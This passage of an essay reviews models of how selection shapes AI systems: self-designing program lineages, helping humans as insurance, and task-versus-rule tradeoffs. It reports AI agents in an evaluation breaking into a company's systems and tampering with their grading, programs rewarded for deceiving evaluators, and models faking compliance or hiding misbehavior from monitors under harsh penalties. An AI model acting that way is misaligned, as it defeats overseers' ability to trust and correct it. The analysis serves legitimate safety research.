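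The comparison with breeding is convincing as long as people do the choosing, but breeding has its own problems. Breeders select for what they notice, and those who wanted bulldogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, people who train AI systems reward answers they believe are true, which, as Hendrycks points out, rewards a system for repeating their mistakes. Breeders also have competitors. If bad-tempered cows gave much more milk, a dairy farmer might have to keep them to stay in business. Hendrycks's argument is mostly about this kind of pressure, so it can apply to breeders too.

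Three mathematical models from 2026 make different assumptions about who controls the copying and what they can observe.

### Systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that write the next generation of programs. Mutations in DNA are small and random, but a program might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree that branches forever and never returns to an earlier program. Humans act like animal breeders in this model. They control each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants, but they don't control what successors it designs.

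Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness can fall toward zero because no better programs are available to select. Even when some programs design better successors than others, the fittest program may not have the most descendants in the long run. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but designs successors with fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but designs successors with fitness 2. If later generations resemble those successors, after ten generations A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 512. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's line its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Lines with a lower exponent than the best available eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population.

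Harris proves that the population's fitness concentrates on the highest value any program can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve every improvement. If they make up 10% of the population and have a fitness of 2, while the rest average 1.5, they become the majority after eight generations, even if the other programs produce no more of them.

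Locking and an upper limit on fitness both matter. Without locking, average fitness may fluctuate forever, even if each program has some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so successful that it swamps all the saved copies. Most of its own successors may be useless, so a large part of the population can keep returning to low fitness.

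Developers could imitate locking by saving the weights of every good model. But a saved model keeps its abilities and may still lose its customers, whereas a locked program in the theory has the same fitness forever, whatever its rivals do.

Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of their real ability and their skill at deceiving human evaluators. If programs inherit the two independently, both rise to their highest reachable levels under the same conditions. If deception instead used up resources that a program needed for its work, selection would produce a compromise between the two. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favor deceiving people.

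A recent incident suggests that automatic grading has risks of its own. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents received cybersecurity tasks. Some 700 of them helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with their grading system. They also found cases of restraint, and Brennan and colleagues caution that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behavior.

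### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favor AI systems that benefit people. In their model, a lineage is a set of AI copies with the same inherited policy. Each copy either performs a service for humans, which uses a fraction c of the resources it could have put into making more copies, or puts all its resources into copying itself. The policy sets the probability that a copy performs the service, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned" behavior.

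Helping humans can benefit a lineage of AI systems because its copies share software and hardware, so one failure can hit all of them at once. Humans can restore some of the copies afterward. If they mostly restore copies that have helped them, helping works as insurance against this aggregate risk, like preparing for rain in a mostly sunny climate.

Let p be the probability of a shock in each generation and s the accuracy with which humans direct their help. That is, they restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. Let h be the lineage's own capacity to restore its copies, as a fraction of what humans provide. If humans give no rewards between shocks, selection favors helping with a probability of

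p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the insurance value of helping. The others subtract for the selfish copies that humans restore by mistake and for the lineage's ability to recover by itself.

Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 10%. If humans never make mistakes and the lineage can't recover alone, the best probability of helping is 20%. If humans are 95% accurate, the best probability falls to about 15%, and below about 86% accuracy it is zero. Even if humans never make mistakes, the best probability is zero once the lineage can restore on its own about a fifth as much as humans can.

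Each copy that helps would leave more copies on average if it didn't. Suppose that between shocks a selfish copy leaves 1.5 copies and a helpful one 1.35, while after a shock a helpful copy leaves one and a selfish copy none. On average, a selfish copy leaves 1.47 copies and a helpful one 1.34. But a lineage of only selfish copies dies out in the first shock. A lineage that helps 20% of the time grows by about 41% per generation in the long run, and one that always helps grows by 34%.

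These figures assume that copies choose independently. If all the copies in a lineage do the same thing at any given time, mixing no longer protects it. In this example, a lineage that can restore a tenth as much as humans can should help about 10% of the time if its copies choose independently, but never if they all make the same choice. Copies of one AI model may well make the same choice when they face the same problem, so this assumption needs testing.

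If humans also reward helpful copies between shocks, and the rewards are large and accurate enough to outweigh what the copies lose by helping, selection favors helping all the time. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human rewards in place of relatedness.

The incentives for AI systems to be helpful may not last on their own. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and people who don't check may benefit anyway, so checking can die out. A growing AI population can also leave too little human help for each copy. If helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 5% and people stop telling helpful copies from selfish ones, the ratio of always-helpful to selfish copies falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations, when shocks are rare.

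Stricter control isn't always better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, humans restrict the copying of systems they judge selfish, but they misjudge 10% of them. Real compliance spreads fastest only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a system's copies. With a lighter penalty, selfish systems spread fastest, and with a heavier one, systems do better by putting resources into a convincing show of compliance. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which strong penalties for misbehavior visible in AI models' reasoning led the models to hide it. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, since nobody has measured the quantities involved.

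### Tradeoffs learned from rewards

Brennan and colleagues study how an AI agent should decide when its task conflicts with a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a confidential document to someone who needs it. In each generation, all copies of the agent face the same situation, and the people they serve approve the same action for every copy. Copies that take that action multiply, and the others disappear.

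This is the same problem as betting on the weather, except that people's verdict replaces the weather. If people approve of completing the task in 80% of generations and of following the rule in the other 20%, the fastest-growing lineage completes the task 80% of the time. If people judge each copy independently in half of the generations, the fastest-growing lineage completes the task 88% of the time.

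Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of policy. The first considers only the task. It wins in a test environment that rewards nothing else, but then fails among people. The second gives the task and the rule fixed weights and tends to choose whichever scores higher. As the stakes of the task rise, it becomes nearly certain to break the rule, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it. The third learns from experience how often people reward each action in each situation, and eventually reaches the best possible long-run growth.

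What an agent has learned can also wear off. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary reward for each action, adds real rewards as they come, and chooses actions in proportion to their totals. After 100 cases in which people rewarded only following the rule, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it then enters a test environment that rewards only completing the task, its rate of rule-breaking reaches 10% after 10 cases and 50% after 100. With 1,000 earlier cases among people, it would take 1,000 to reach 50%, or fewer if the agent forgot old cases.

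### Successful lineages and coherent agents

None of these models predicts coherent individual agents. Harris's programs have no preferences, only a fitness and a set of probabilities for the successors they design. A program that constantly contradicted itself would still spread if people gave its line enough computing power. In the other two models, selection maximizes the long-run growth of a lineage, and the winning lineage often contains copies that do opposite things in the same situation. Someone who tested a single copy would think it was choosing at random. Such behavior need not be a mistake, as with Grafen's mothers who put all their effort into one kind of offspring.

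The comparison of policies is even some evidence against coherence. The policy with fixed weights applies the same exchange rate between task and conduct everywhere, as it should according to the argument about removing waste. But Brennan and colleagues show that even the best fixed weights can reduce the lineage's growth when people treat some rules as absolute and are divided about others. The learned policy does better because it handles each situation separately, but it also copies any inconsistency in what people reward. If people approve of sharing a sensitive file to save an hour but disapprove of sharing an equally sensitive one to save a day, selection favors an assistant that does the same.

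Markets may add pressure toward consistency that these models leave out. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has circular preferences and loses $2 each time it completes a cycle of trades. If suppliers' agents exploit this 50 times a day, the company loses $36,500 a year and will probably notice. It might replace the agent, or it might add a simple accounting program that blocks such trades, which would make the combined product more coherent without changing the model inside it.

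### Obstacles that would recur

Some obstacles that keep organisms from maximizing fitness would also affect AI systems. One is that success depends on what rivals do. A negotiating agent that never gives way does well while most others compromise, but badly once many companies use it, because two such agents never reach a deal. Harris's theory leaves out interactions between lineages, and Lo and Zhao include only a few, such as competition for human help. Hendrycks himself expects arms races that waste resources and often leave nobody better off. If he is right about these arms races, competition may spread selfish systems without making AI systems more successful on average.

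Changing conditions are likely to be a greater problem for AI systems than for most organisms. New models, prices and laws arrive every few months, while selection alone can be slow. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when human control over copying ends. The population took a median of between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 12 to 45 human ones, to come close to the behavior the new conditions favored. The favored behavior would probably have changed many times by then. Deliberate redesign is much faster, but it follows the developer's idea of what will succeed, which may be wrong.

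Errors that do little harm could also persist. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so selection can remove a slightly harmful gene without removing the good genes that occurred with it. Customers have to accept or reject a whole model, and a customer is unlikely to give up the best programming assistant because of an inconsistency that costs a cent a day. Developers can correct such flaws individually, but someone has to look for them, and few customers will complain that a model prefers gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A.
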